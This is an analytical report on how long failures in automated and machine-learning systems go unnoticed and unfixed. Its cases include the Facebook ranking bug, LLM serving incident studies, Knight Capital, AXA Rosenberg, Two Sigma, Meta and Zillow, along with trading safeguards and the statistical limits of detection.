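Accounts differ on how much harm the failure did per hour. The internal report estimated that up to half of all News Feed views were at potential risk. Meta's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, replied that The Verge had "vastly overstated what this bug was", according to The Star's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook*. He also said that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on problematic content and that only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for promotion or downranking.

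Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* that Osborne gave no data to support this. The article also didn't establish how many posts the bug had promoted or how many extra views they had received. The two sides' figures may even be compatible. If the faulty code handled half of all views but few posts were due for downranking, the bug would have left most of those views unchanged. The 30% figure doesn't resolve this either, because it is a peak for one group of accounts. The dates in this case are much better established than the size of the harm.

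Later retellings made the record less accurate. Gizmodo's *Oopsies* changed half of all views to half of all users, and applied the 30% rise to nudity, violence and Russian state media as well as misinformation. It also repeated a mistake about Facebook's severity scale that The Verge had corrected on the evening of publication. The AI Incident Database groups several press reports under this incident, but they are all based on The Verge's article, so they don't independently confirm it.

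### Why average delays mislead

An incident enters the data only after someone has found it. This alone can make the average detection delay calculated from coded records far shorter than the true average.

Suppose 100 failures start at even intervals over a year. People find half of them after one month and the other half after 24 months, so the true average delay is 12.5 months. At the end of the year, the records contain only about 46 failures, which started in the first 11 months and were each found after one month, so the recorded average delay is one month. Of the 54 failures that nobody has found yet, 50 will take 24 months to find.

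More data can create a false trend. If failures keep starting at the same rate, people find 50 quick ones in the second year, each after one month. In the third year they find another 50 quick ones and the first 50 slow ones, which took 24 months to find. The average delay among new entries rises from one month to 12.5 months, so monitoring seems to have become much worse even though it hasn't changed.

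The bias persists as long as the number of failures keeps growing. The slow failures that people discover today began two years ago. If the number of new failures doubles each year, only a quarter as many were starting then, so about four in five new entries are quick failures. The recorded average settles near six months, less than half the true figure. The use of AI systems has grown fast, so real incident data may well have this bias.

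Publicity creates the opposite bias, since a failure that ran for years is more newsworthy than one fixed within hours. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Late discovery is the main bias in a company's internal log, while both biases affect a database built from news reports.

An analyst can reduce the bias from late discovery by grouping failures by start date and leaving out the recent groups. In the example, an analyst who waits until the end of the third year and counts only the failures that began in the first year will find all 100 and get the right average. In practice, nobody knows the longest delay in advance, and failures that nobody ever finds never enter the data.

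Even with complete data, the average duration can be far from typical. Chu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's incidents took 3.64 hours to resolve on average, but the median was 1.32 hours, because a few long incidents pulled the average up. The median is a better guide to how long the next outage is likely to last, but the long incidents may account for most of the harm, so a summary needs to include both the median and the long incidents.

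### What share of failures monitors catch

Monitors caught a larger share of incidents in a later Microsoft study than the 61.7% Chen and colleagues found in generative AI services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs language models for customers. In 115 of them (74%), an automatic alert came before any customer's report.

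Monitors caught three-quarters of the 156 language-model incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, but every one of those incidents produced an error code, the number a server returns when it cannot complete a request. The most common, in 115 cases, was the general code for a server fault, and most of the others indicated timeouts or overload. When a model gives a fluent but wrong answer, the server returns the code for success, so the study does not measure how often monitors catch that kind of failure.

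The missed incidents also tended to be the ones that needed action. Of the 156 incidents, 75 ended without any repair because the problem passed or the system recovered by itself. Monitors caught 61 of those (81%), compared with 54 (67%) of the 81 that needed action, such as a code change, a restart or extra capacity.

Some failures went unnoticed because the affected endpoint, the address to which a customer's software sends its requests, received little traffic. An alert that requires a certain number of errors may take a long time to go off when requests are rare. Since 150 of the 156 incidents affected a single endpoint, a monitor that tracked only the platform's total error rate could easily have missed many of them.

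Chen and colleagues' data did include some silent failures. Of the serious incidents they studied in depth, 14.5% involved what they call invalid inference, where the service returned a faulty answer without an error. The answer was poor in 10.7% of the serious incidents, and in the other 3.8% a content filter had malfunctioned, either letting harmful text through or blocking harmless text. Users often had to report such incidents themselves, because many monitors were adapted from tools for other cloud services.

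The generative services also had less varied monitoring. Chen and colleagues counted about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. This fits with the larger share of incidents that people had to report, although both differences may arise because the generative services are new.

The 14.5% figure probably underestimates how common bad answers are. The sample included only incidents with a high severity rating and a detailed explanation of their cause. A slight decline in quality might not get that rating, and its cause is often hard to establish. Chen and colleagues note that a single strange output could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or customer misuse.

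In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) coded 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, postmortems and press reports. In 19 of them (53%), no alert had gone off, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the failure.

This figure is fragile. Five of the 19 are evaluation failures, a category Bajaj treats as silent by definition because the broken part is the system that should have measured the problem. Without that category, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. A second engineer independently classified 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but that exercise tested the failure categories, not the detection times.

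The sample also mixes very different events. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, a failure that depended on whether the user checked the answer. In another, errors in the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was ordinary software with no learned model, led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people.

Bajaj argues that a bias towards dramatic cases does not explain the high share of silent failures, because none of the four public infrastructure failures was silent. This shows that the coding separates crashes from quieter failures. It does not show that the sources contain the two in realistic proportions, since a crash that a monitor catches within minutes rarely ends up in court.

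To learn the true share, a company would have to look for failures without waiting for a signal, for instance by checking a random sample of past outputs and counting the problems missing from its log. None of these studies did this.

### How long the recorded failures lasted

Published durations are hard to compare, because researchers start the clock at different points. Ranganathan and colleagues measure the time to mitigate from onset, so it includes the detection delay. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, returned to the same 156 incidents and gave the figures by month:

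| Month in 2025 | Median time from onset to mitigation | Time that the slowest quarter exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| April | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| May | 7 hours | 49 hours |
| June | 6 hours | 12 hours |

The median improved slowly and steadily, so anyone who followed only that figure would have missed a bad May. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute much of the long tail to repairs that engineers had to make by hand. They report only the combined time for detection and response, so an outsider cannot tell how much of those 49 hours passed before anyone noticed the failure.

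Chu and colleagues used status pages to compare eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. The median time to resolve an incident was around an hour for each service. More than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours, and 6% to 8% lasted over a day, depending on the company.

These times are counted from the company's announcement that it is investigating, so they leave out the detection delay. About 30% of the reports had no such announcement, and timing had to start at a later update. In 62 reports, the only entry was a notice that the problem was over. Only 6% of reports came with a postmortem that might have filled the gaps. The figures therefore measure how long companies took to fix outages they had already acknowledged, and they would be the same if every outage had first gone unnoticed for a week.

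Users' complaints offer a check that doesn't depend on the company. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes how the network-testing firm Ookla used US Downdetector reports to count the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints. Across four major AI apps, the count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Growth in use may explain some of the rise. Complaints also rarely cover answers that users don't know to be wrong.

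Chen and colleagues found that incidents in generative AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate, on average, as incidents in other services. The gap appeared at every level of severity and for every type of repair. Microsoft did not let the researchers publish actual durations, so they give the averages, 1.12 and 0.65, in unnamed units.

Chen and colleagues also found that incidents reported by monitors ended sooner than those reported by people. An alert often comes with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide, which saves time. But monitors mostly catch failures that someone anticipated, and those may be easier to fix however they are detected, so the comparison doesn't show how much time a new monitor would save.

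The study also excluded incidents that were still open, so the failures that take longest to fix are the most likely to be missing, as are those that take longest to discover. The effect may be largest for minor incidents, which had the longest resolution times because engineers often left them open.

Of these researchers, only Bajaj publishes detection times. The overall median was 72 hours, and medians by category ranged from two hours for infrastructure failures to 720 hours, or 30 days, for evaluation failures. The order is plausible, but the shortest and longest medians are each based on four or five public incidents. The overall median also doesn't reflect how long the longest cases went unnoticed. A single failure that went unnoticed for ten years would raise the average of 36 incidents above 100 days, while the median could stay at 72 hours.

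### Counting outages by cause

Papasian and Underwood's review of a Google pipeline covers a much longer period, about a decade, but it examines the causes of failures rather than delays in noticing them. McGlohon attributes 30% of outages to machine learning, but this figure does not measure machine learning's share of the harm.

If the machine learning failures had lasted ten times as long as the others, they would have made up 81% of the total outage time. It is plausible that they lasted longer, since a bad model, unlike a crashed server, can keep serving predictions, but a count of causes doesn't show how long each failure lasted.

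The review may also have missed some failures of model quality. According to *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021), it is an unsolved question whether the developers who built the model or the reliability engineers who keep the service running should handle these failures. If developers noticed a decline on their own dashboards and retrained the model, the reliability engineers might never have recorded an outage.

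## Trading systems: errors found in minutes and errors found after years

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has published orders with detailed timelines of two trading failures. One firm noticed its error as soon as it began to do damage, while the other's ran for about two years before anyone found it. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

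### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router, SMARS, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake, and Knight lost more than $460 million. SMARS followed rules that programmers had written and contained no learned model. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to old code and a faulty installation.

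SMARS took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and filled them by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done this job. It counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was full.

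In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to handle small investors' orders in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace existing code called Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that tells the router which code to run. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, no second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Releasing code in stages often exposes a fault before it spreads, but this code had little live use during the staged release because the exchange's programme only began on 1 August.

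The first signs came at about 8:01 that morning, when some early orders caused an internal system to send emails that named SMARS and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The emails do not count as notice because nobody treated them as a sign of trouble. But anyone who had acted on the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it did any harm.

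When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Within about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in others. The loss works out at roughly $10 million per minute of trading, although part of it came later, as Knight closed the positions.

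Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, so the detection delay was a few minutes at most, and response delay made up nearly all of the 45 minutes. The account where the positions were building up held trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

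Knight also had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Going back to an earlier version is usually a safe first step, but this earlier version contained the fault, so Power Peg began running on those servers as well.

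The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that rate, even an automatic block at $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. The loss would then have been around $7 million, if it grew in proportion to the positions.

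Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. On Monday morning the desk sent out automated price quotes based on that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems might send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred.

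### AXA Rosenberg's risk model

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a computer model that picked shares largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes the model's three parts. The Alpha Model assessed companies by their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated each share's risk, including "common factor" risks, which come from traits that many shares have in common, such as industry or country. The Optimizer balanced the results of the other two parts and recommended a portfolio.

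The firm began using a new Risk Model in April 2007. Some of its components sent their results as decimals and others as percentages. The Optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals, but the code linking it to the Risk Model did not do this. If a risk of 5% is sent as 0.05 and read as a percentage, it is understated a hundredfold. The error effectively removed common factor risks from the calculation, so the Optimizer did little to avoid putting too much of a portfolio into one industry.

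This was a silent failure, since the model kept recommending portfolios that looked normal. Like Knight's, the error was in hand-written code rather than in anything a model had learned. Two programmers had done most of the work on the link, and nobody independently checked it. The firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error.

In June 2009 an employee working on the next version of the Risk Model compared it with the existing one, got unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion. The employee wanted to fix the error immediately. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), the firm's chairman and co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet and leave the error in place until the new version was ready. Rosenberg owned or controlled 21% of the firm, and only he and a small group of trusted employees could see all the model's code.

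The London team investigating the model's performance learned of the error in early September 2009. On 24 September a committee approved a change that fixed it for portfolios managed in the United States, though some members did not know the error existed. In early October, when a director asked about the model's poor results, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The fix reached the other portfolios in late October and early November. An employee informed the chief executive of the error in late November, and clients learned of it on 15 April 2010, more than nine months after its discovery.

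The error harmed 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216.8 million. The SEC (2012) reported that clients had recovered the full amount and that its enforcement actions in the case were its first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

Clients had complained about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, and those complaints had led the London team to begin testing the model by the start of 2009. Somebody at the firm was therefore treating the results as a possible problem months before the diagnosis in June 2009. If the start of 2009 is taken as the date of notice, the detection delay was about 20 months, rather than the 26 months counted to June, and the response delay was about nine months for the US portfolios. The concealment prolonged the last part of the response, but it cannot explain why the error ran for so long before anyone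 looked.

### Why poor returns did not reveal the error

AXA Rosenberg's error cost clients an average of about $7 million a month, less than Knight lost in a minute. The loss was also spread over hundreds of portfolios whose values rose and fell every day for other reasons.

The size of those other movements determines how long a loss can stay hidden. Suppose an error costs a fund 1% a year compared with its benchmark, the share index against which clients judge it, and the gap between fund and benchmark has a volatility (standard deviation) of 4% a year because the fund holds different shares from the index. The monthly shortfall is 1% ÷ 12 = 0.083%, and the monthly volatility is 4% ÷ √12 = 1.155%.

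Averaging over more months reduces the noise, but only with the square root of their number. After *n* months, the uncertainty in the average monthly gap is 1.155% ÷ √*n*. A common rule of thumb treats a shortfall as real once it is twice this uncertainty, which requires

*n* = (2 × 1.155 ÷ 0.0833)² ≈ 768 months, or 64 years.

This assumes that one month's gap does not affect the next. Even after 64 years, the fund would have only about an even chance of crossing the threshold, because luck could hide part of the shortfall. With a volatility of 2%, the wait would fall to 16 years. Someone who ignored the benchmark and watched only the fund's own returns, with a volatility of perhaps 15%, would need 900 years.

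AXA Rosenberg's error had run for 26 months when the employee found it. With a volatility of 4%, only a shortfall of at least 5.4% a year would have stood out by then. Those months also included the 2008 financial crisis, when share prices moved violently. After the discovery, the firm kept telling clients that market volatility was to blame for the underperformance. The SEC found this misleading because the error was partly responsible, but clients could not have disproved the firm's explanation from their returns.

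The 1,421 portfolios all relied on the same model, so many of them would have had good and bad months together, and pooling them would have removed only part of the noise.

The employee's comparison avoided this problem. When two versions of a model receive the same data for the same day, market movements affect both equally, so any difference comes from the models, and a wrongly scaled number can show up in a single run. The firm could also have measured how much of each portfolio was in each industry, which it could read from the holdings on any day without waiting for returns. Clients noticed the excess exposure without access to the code, and a monitor that compared the industry shares with the intended range would have had a good chance of revealing the error within weeks.

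### Two Sigma's unapproved changes

In January 2025 the SEC announced a settlement with Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades on forecasts from computer models. Staff had recognised by March 2019 at the latest that people could alter some of these models without approval, but the firm did not address the weakness until August 2023. One employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

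The employee acted deliberately, but the case counts as an incident because the operator, Two Sigma, did not intend the changes. Staff had also seen the weakness without evidence from returns. The repair came at least 53 months after that warning, so the firm had ample time to restrict who could change a model.

An altered forecasting model still produces forecasts, and the effect of the change on returns can be as hard to see as AXA Rosenberg's error was. But a program could compare each live model's settings with the approved version every night and report any difference, and market noise would not affect the result.

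| Firm | Who noticed first | Detection delay | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Senior staff who saw positions building up | A few minutes at most | Most of the 45 minutes |
| AXA Rosenberg | Clients, whose complaints led a London team to test the model | About 20 months | About 9 months for US portfolios, 10 for others |
| Two Sigma | Staff who recognised the weakness | Does not apply to a weakness that staff knew about | At least 53 months from warning to repair |

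People gave the first useful warning in all three cases. Knight's staff could tell something was wrong without statistics, because an account limited to $2 million held positions worth billions. An automatic block would have prevented almost all of Knight's losses, whereas a quicker alert would have made little difference. At AXA Rosenberg, acting at once on the first complaints could have shortened the error's duration by only about a third, so most of the possible improvement lay in checking the code and the portfolios earlier.

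### Limits, kill functions and trading halts

Financial regulators require trading firms to have automatic safeguards that few other users of automated systems must have. In the United States, the market access rule (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls designed to stop orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or that appear to be erroneous. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that its controls comply with the rule.

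Pre-trade controls run before an order leaves the firm, so they can act before a person notices a problem. European rules require several of these controls. Price collars reject orders priced too far from the market, and other limits cap the value and volume of an order, the number of messages a firm sends, and how often a strategy can repeat automatically.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains how firms should apply these limits. Traders must not be able to override a "hard block" on their own, and any change to it should involve risk and compliance staff. ESMA also recommends "soft blocks", which are warnings at a lower threshold that the trader may dismiss. When a program splits up a parent order, the firm should check that the child orders do not add up to more than the original. ESMA intends this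 check, which Knight needed in 2012, to prevent loops.

*Article 12 Kill functionality* also requires European firms to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or desk sent each one. Being able to identify the source of orders would have helped Knight's staff, who could not tell where their positions were coming from. But a kill function does not reverse completed trades. It would have had to work within seconds to prevent most of Knight's loss, and somebody would also have had to stop SMARS from sending new orders.

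*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), reproduced in the FCA Handbook, requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor all of a firm's algorithmic trading in real time while the firm is sending orders. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent. It also rules out the IT department, which lacks the power to challenge a trader. At Knight, the technology team was left to deal with the failure largely by itself.

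The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) adds a safeguard outside the firm by requiring trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue can use it when a member is technically unable to delete its own orders and asks for help, or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. A firm whose own controls have failed can therefore ask another organisation to cancel its orders, an option that an online shop with a faulty pricing model usually lacks.

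Exchanges can also halt trading in a share whose price moves sharply. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* explains that US exchanges introduced single-stock circuit breakers on a trial basis after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and quickly recovered. Halts give other traders time to react, but price moves trigger them, not one firm's positions. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC linked its trades to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of them. A halt set at that level would have let Knight keep trading most of the others.

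### Evidence on whether the safeguards work

The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when SMARS failed, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. In that review, Knight largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for use in the opening auction. All 212 parent orders that led to the losses were of that kind.

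The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. The case suggests that neither a legal duty nor a chief executive's signature ensures that a pre-trade limit exists. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate without noticing that, through a drafting error, it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The case is poor evidence against pre-trade limits, because the firm had no working limit at the point where the orders left.

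More recent inspections found that basic controls had become normal. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order breaching a limit. Firms also released new algorithms slowly, some starting with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

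The FCA found more weaknesses in the human part of the oversight. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked. Other firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that it had used attestations with two of the ten firms. An attestation is a formal assurance that a firm will make the required progress.

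ESMA was less positive about the controls themselves. Its briefing draws on a 2024 review that it carried out with national regulators, following a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but ESMA found the way firms set up and governed them "often divergent and not always robust". The two regulators looked at different firms, and the FCA's sample was small, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

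Neither review measured how many erroneous orders the controls had stopped or how much money they had saved. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control is triggered. These counts would be more informative if firms also recorded how many of the blocked orders were erroneous and how many erroneous orders got through. If a limit never blocks an order, it may be set too high, or the firm may not have made a large mistake yet.

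Pre-trade limits are also designed for errors like Knight's. AXA Rosenberg's model, or an altered model at Two Sigma, could choose the wrong mix of shares through orders that each had a normal price and size, so limits on single orders would not reliably catch the error. ESMA's guidance on changes to algorithms is more relevant. Firms must approve, record and date every material change, and must test the algorithm again afterwards. ESMA says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine learning component, and it warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

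That warning matters more as firms use learned models to decide what to trade. ESMA notes that some firms now generate trading signals with deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI, and that other software often turns these signals into orders with no human involved. It asks firms to consider this when they set their limits, but the briefing is not binding. The EU AI Act also does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so its future duty to report serious incidents would not cover these systems.

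## Advertising, recommendation, pricing and scoring systems

Systems that place advertisements, recommend videos, price houses or score web traffic make huge numbers of small decisions, few of which are obviously wrong on their own. If a player ignores an advertisement in a game, the targeting may have been poor, but most players ignore most advertisements anyway. An offer of $420,000 for a house may be too high, but nobody can be sure until the house sells again. A fault therefore shows up only in aggregates, such as revenue or average prices, which also rise and fall for ordinary reasons.

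Random noise is less of an obstacle here than it was at AXA Rosenberg. Suppose 1% of the players who see an advertisement for a game install it, and a fault lowers the rate to 0.9%. By the same rule of thumb as before, the drop stands out once it is twice the uncertainty in the measured rate:

0.001 = 2 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ *n*), so *n* = 39,600 advertisements.

A large network shows that many advertisements within minutes. Its engineers would soon know that the rate had fallen, but a public holiday or a rival's new game could lower it by as much as a failure would. More data would not help them tell these causes apart, because a holiday affects every advertisement at once.

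### Unity's ad-targeting tool

Unity sells software for making video games and runs a network that places advertisements in them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to choose which players see an advertisement. In May 2022 Unity's chief executive, John Riccitiello, told investors that two faults had damaged its advertising business. According to Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), a fault in its platform made Pinpointer less accurate, and the company lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it took in bad data from a large customer.

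Riccitiello gave no date for either fault and did not say who noticed them. Operate, the division that sells advertising, started strongly in January and slowed sharply in February and March, so the faults probably began around the start of February. Unity was now adding monitoring and alerting for complex data problems, which suggests that its existing monitors had missed these faults or detected them late.

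The trouble was hard to see in the company's total revenue, which rose 36% from a year earlier to a record $320 million because Create, the division that sells the game-making software, grew by 65%. Operate's revenue also rose, by 26%. In a press release about the results, Unity (2022) quoted Riccitiello on "slower growth in Operate". Comparing Operate's revenue in January and March would have revealed more, but Unity published quarterly figures, not monthly ones.

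Unity expected the faults to cost about $110 million in 2022, with roughly 60% in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Those shares add up to 100%, so the estimate seems to leave out revenue lost in February and March. It does include some indirect costs from delaying other products while engineers worked on the repair.

The losses were expected to continue long after the diagnosis because a model trained on bad data keeps making the same errors until someone retrains it. Unity had to rebuild the data, train and improve the models, and then wait for advertisers to increase their spending again. Comparing each customer's new data with their past data before training might have avoided all three steps.

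### Meta's advertising overspend

On Sunday 23 April 2023, many Facebook advertisers could see from their own bills that their accounts had spent far more than usual overnight. *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s*, an article in the trade outlet Search Engine Land (2023), quotes a statement in which Meta told a group for advertisers that the problem began at 1 a.m. Pacific time. Some advertisers spent up to four times their daily budget within hours, and their average cost of winning a customer nearly tripled.

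Meta acknowledged the problem within hours of the first reports, according to Social Media Today (2023), and announced a fix the same Sunday, according to AdExchanger. The failure therefore lasted less than a day. Advertisers were the first to report it publicly, but Meta has not disclosed whether a monitor had already alerted its staff. A monitor that checked only for falls in revenue would not have raised an alert, because overspending by advertisers increases Meta's revenue.

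The size of the overspend is in dispute. Silicon Republic reported that the analytics company Triple Whale found average spending at about 2,300 US shops to be 147% above a typical Sunday. Meta's system is allowed to exceed a daily budget by up to 25%, and gHacks' *Meta's ad system glitch leads to overspending fury* (2023) quotes a Meta spokesperson who saw no sign that spending had gone beyond this. Both statements could be true only if the shops normally spent about half of their budgets or less, since 2.47 times 51% is about 125%. The reports of accounts spending four times their budget contradict Meta's statement.

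An advertiser could also lose money without going over budget. Social Media Today reported that some buyers saw the price of a thousand ad views rise by 200% to 500% in a day. When the price triples, a fixed budget buys a third as many views.

MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* reports that companies avoided the problem if they had set cost caps, which limit how much an advertiser pays for each result. A cost cap works like the pre-trade limits in the previous section. Advertisers without one had to pause their campaigns by hand, and one complaint in Search Engine Land was that Meta's automation had switched paused advertisements back on.

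Refunds began on 12 May, nearly three weeks after the fix, and took longer to reach many smaller advertisers. Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* reports that Meta blamed an automated system, which could mean a learned model, an ordinary program or a wrong setting. The case therefore shows who bore the cost of the failure, but little about which test would have prevented it.

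### Violent videos in Instagram Reels

A recommendation system selects the short videos each user sees in Instagram's Reels feed. In late February 2025, users complained that Reels was showing them one video after another of people being beaten or killed. Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised for an "error" and said it had fixed the problem, but did not explain the cause.

Press reports differ by a day on when users complained and when Meta fixed the problem. Duffy, in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, dates the complaints to Tuesday 25 February. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* dates them to Wednesday and Meta's statement to Thursday, while The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025) says Meta announced the fix on Wednesday. The failure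 therefore lasted at most about two days after the first public complaints. Nobody outside Meta knows how long it had lasted before then, or whether staff already knew about it.

The number of people affected is also unknown. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports that some of the videos had millions of views and that Instagram declined to reveal the full scale.

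The software could treat each recommendation as normal, because Instagram allows some graphic footage, for example to raise awareness of an issue. But many of the videos already carried Instagram's "sensitive content" label, and users reported seeing gore even with their content filter on its strictest setting. Meta could have monitored what share of the videos it recommended to users with the strictest setting carried the label. Holidays and news events should barely change that share, so a sudden rise would have been much easier to interpret than a change in viewing time or complaints.

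Meta's fix ended the surge of violent videos but did not remove all such material. Between February and April 2025, a CBS News investigation identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted short videos of real violence. A monitor on all recommendations would therefore have needed a baseline to detect the surge, as Facebook's engineers had when they noticed a surge of misinformation in 2021.

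### Zillow's home-buying programme

The property-listings company Zillow began buying houses through Zillow Offers in 2018. It used a pricing algorithm to help set cash offers to owners, then renovated and resold the houses. To make a profit, it had to predict what each house would sell for three to six months later.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

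Forecasting errors explain why Zillow lost money on a typical house, but the total loss also depended on how many houses it chose to buy. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). A sale shows whether an earlier forecast was accurate, so Zillow was making about three new forecasts for every one it could check. If it had bought only as many homes as it sold and overpaid by the same average amount, the write-down would have been about $95 million.

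Investors who sued Zillow allege that managers also raised the algorithm's prices. Zillow's *Appendix* (2026), which reproduces the court rulings, summarises their claims. Zillow was losing houses to rival buyers, so it launched "Project Ketchup". Purchasing managers then allegedly added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's price, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow allegedly also cut what it paid contractors, and many of them then turned down work. Unrenovated houses piled up, which left Zillow exposed to a fall in the market for longer.

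Zillow and the lead plaintiff, Jaeger, describe the overlays differently. Jaeger's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) argues that managers overrode the algorithm from March 2021 while Zillow credited its growth to better pricing models. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) refers to manual adjustments made to improve the algorithms' accuracy.

*Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Zillow agreed to the payment in October 2026. The settlement still needs court approval. A trial might have established how much of the loss came from the model, but the settlement would not, because it concerns what Zillow told its investors.

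How much of the $304 million write-down the overlays explain depends on their average size, which neither side's court filing gives. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home that Zillow bought that quarter. At the end of October, Zillow was reportedly trying to sell 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. By a rough calculation at that price, an average overlay of 7% would add $28,000 per house and account for nearly all of the write-down, while an average of 2% would add $8,000 and account for about a quarter.

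Overpaying for a house because of a forecasting error is an incident, since Zillow did not intend it, while deliberately bidding above the algorithm's price is a business decision, even if it turns out badly. Zillow could have distinguished them by separately recording the algorithm's forecast, the managers' adjustment and the final offer, and comparing each with the resale price.

A home-buying algorithm that is right on average can still lose money. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the algorithm offers $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other. Its average error is zero, but only the second owner is likely to accept, in which case the company overpays by $20,000. A monitor therefore has to measure the error on accepted offers separately from the rest.

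Zillow could also have seen that something was wrong before its houses sold, by checking every day whether it was listing them for less than it had paid. It had both prices for every house it listed. On 31 October, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that many of Zillow's houses were listed below their purchase price. A fall in the market would also have lowered listing prices relative to purchase prices, but Zillow needed to know about that too.

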